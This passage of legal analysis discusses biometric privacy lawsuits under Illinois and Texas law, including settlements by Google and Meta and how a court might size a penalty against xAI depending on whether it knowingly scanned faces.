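Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change what companies do. When Google settled in 2022, a spokesman said the company would ask Illinois users of Google Photos to opt in to face grouping, then do the same nationwide. But the risk of a suit can also keep products out of Illinois. If the *Marin* plaintiffs are right about why Meta withheld its translation feature, people in the state went without a service they might have agreed to use.

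In Texas, only the attorney general can sue under the state's biometric privacy law. He won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta in 2024, more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. But the case came late, and the money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces Meta had allegedly scanned.

The case for a large penalty depends on how clearly xAI knew it was scanning faces. If it ran a face recognition network on selfies, it could have avoided liability under section 15(b) by adding a consent screen, and the full $1,000 or $5,000 would be easier to justify. If it used only general embeddings and a court later decided that those counted as face geometry, the penalty would do less to deter deliberate violations, because xAI could reasonably have believed the act didn't apply. A judge could consider that when using the discretion described in *Cothron*, and could also reduce an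 award if it was unconstitutionally disproportionate to the harm.
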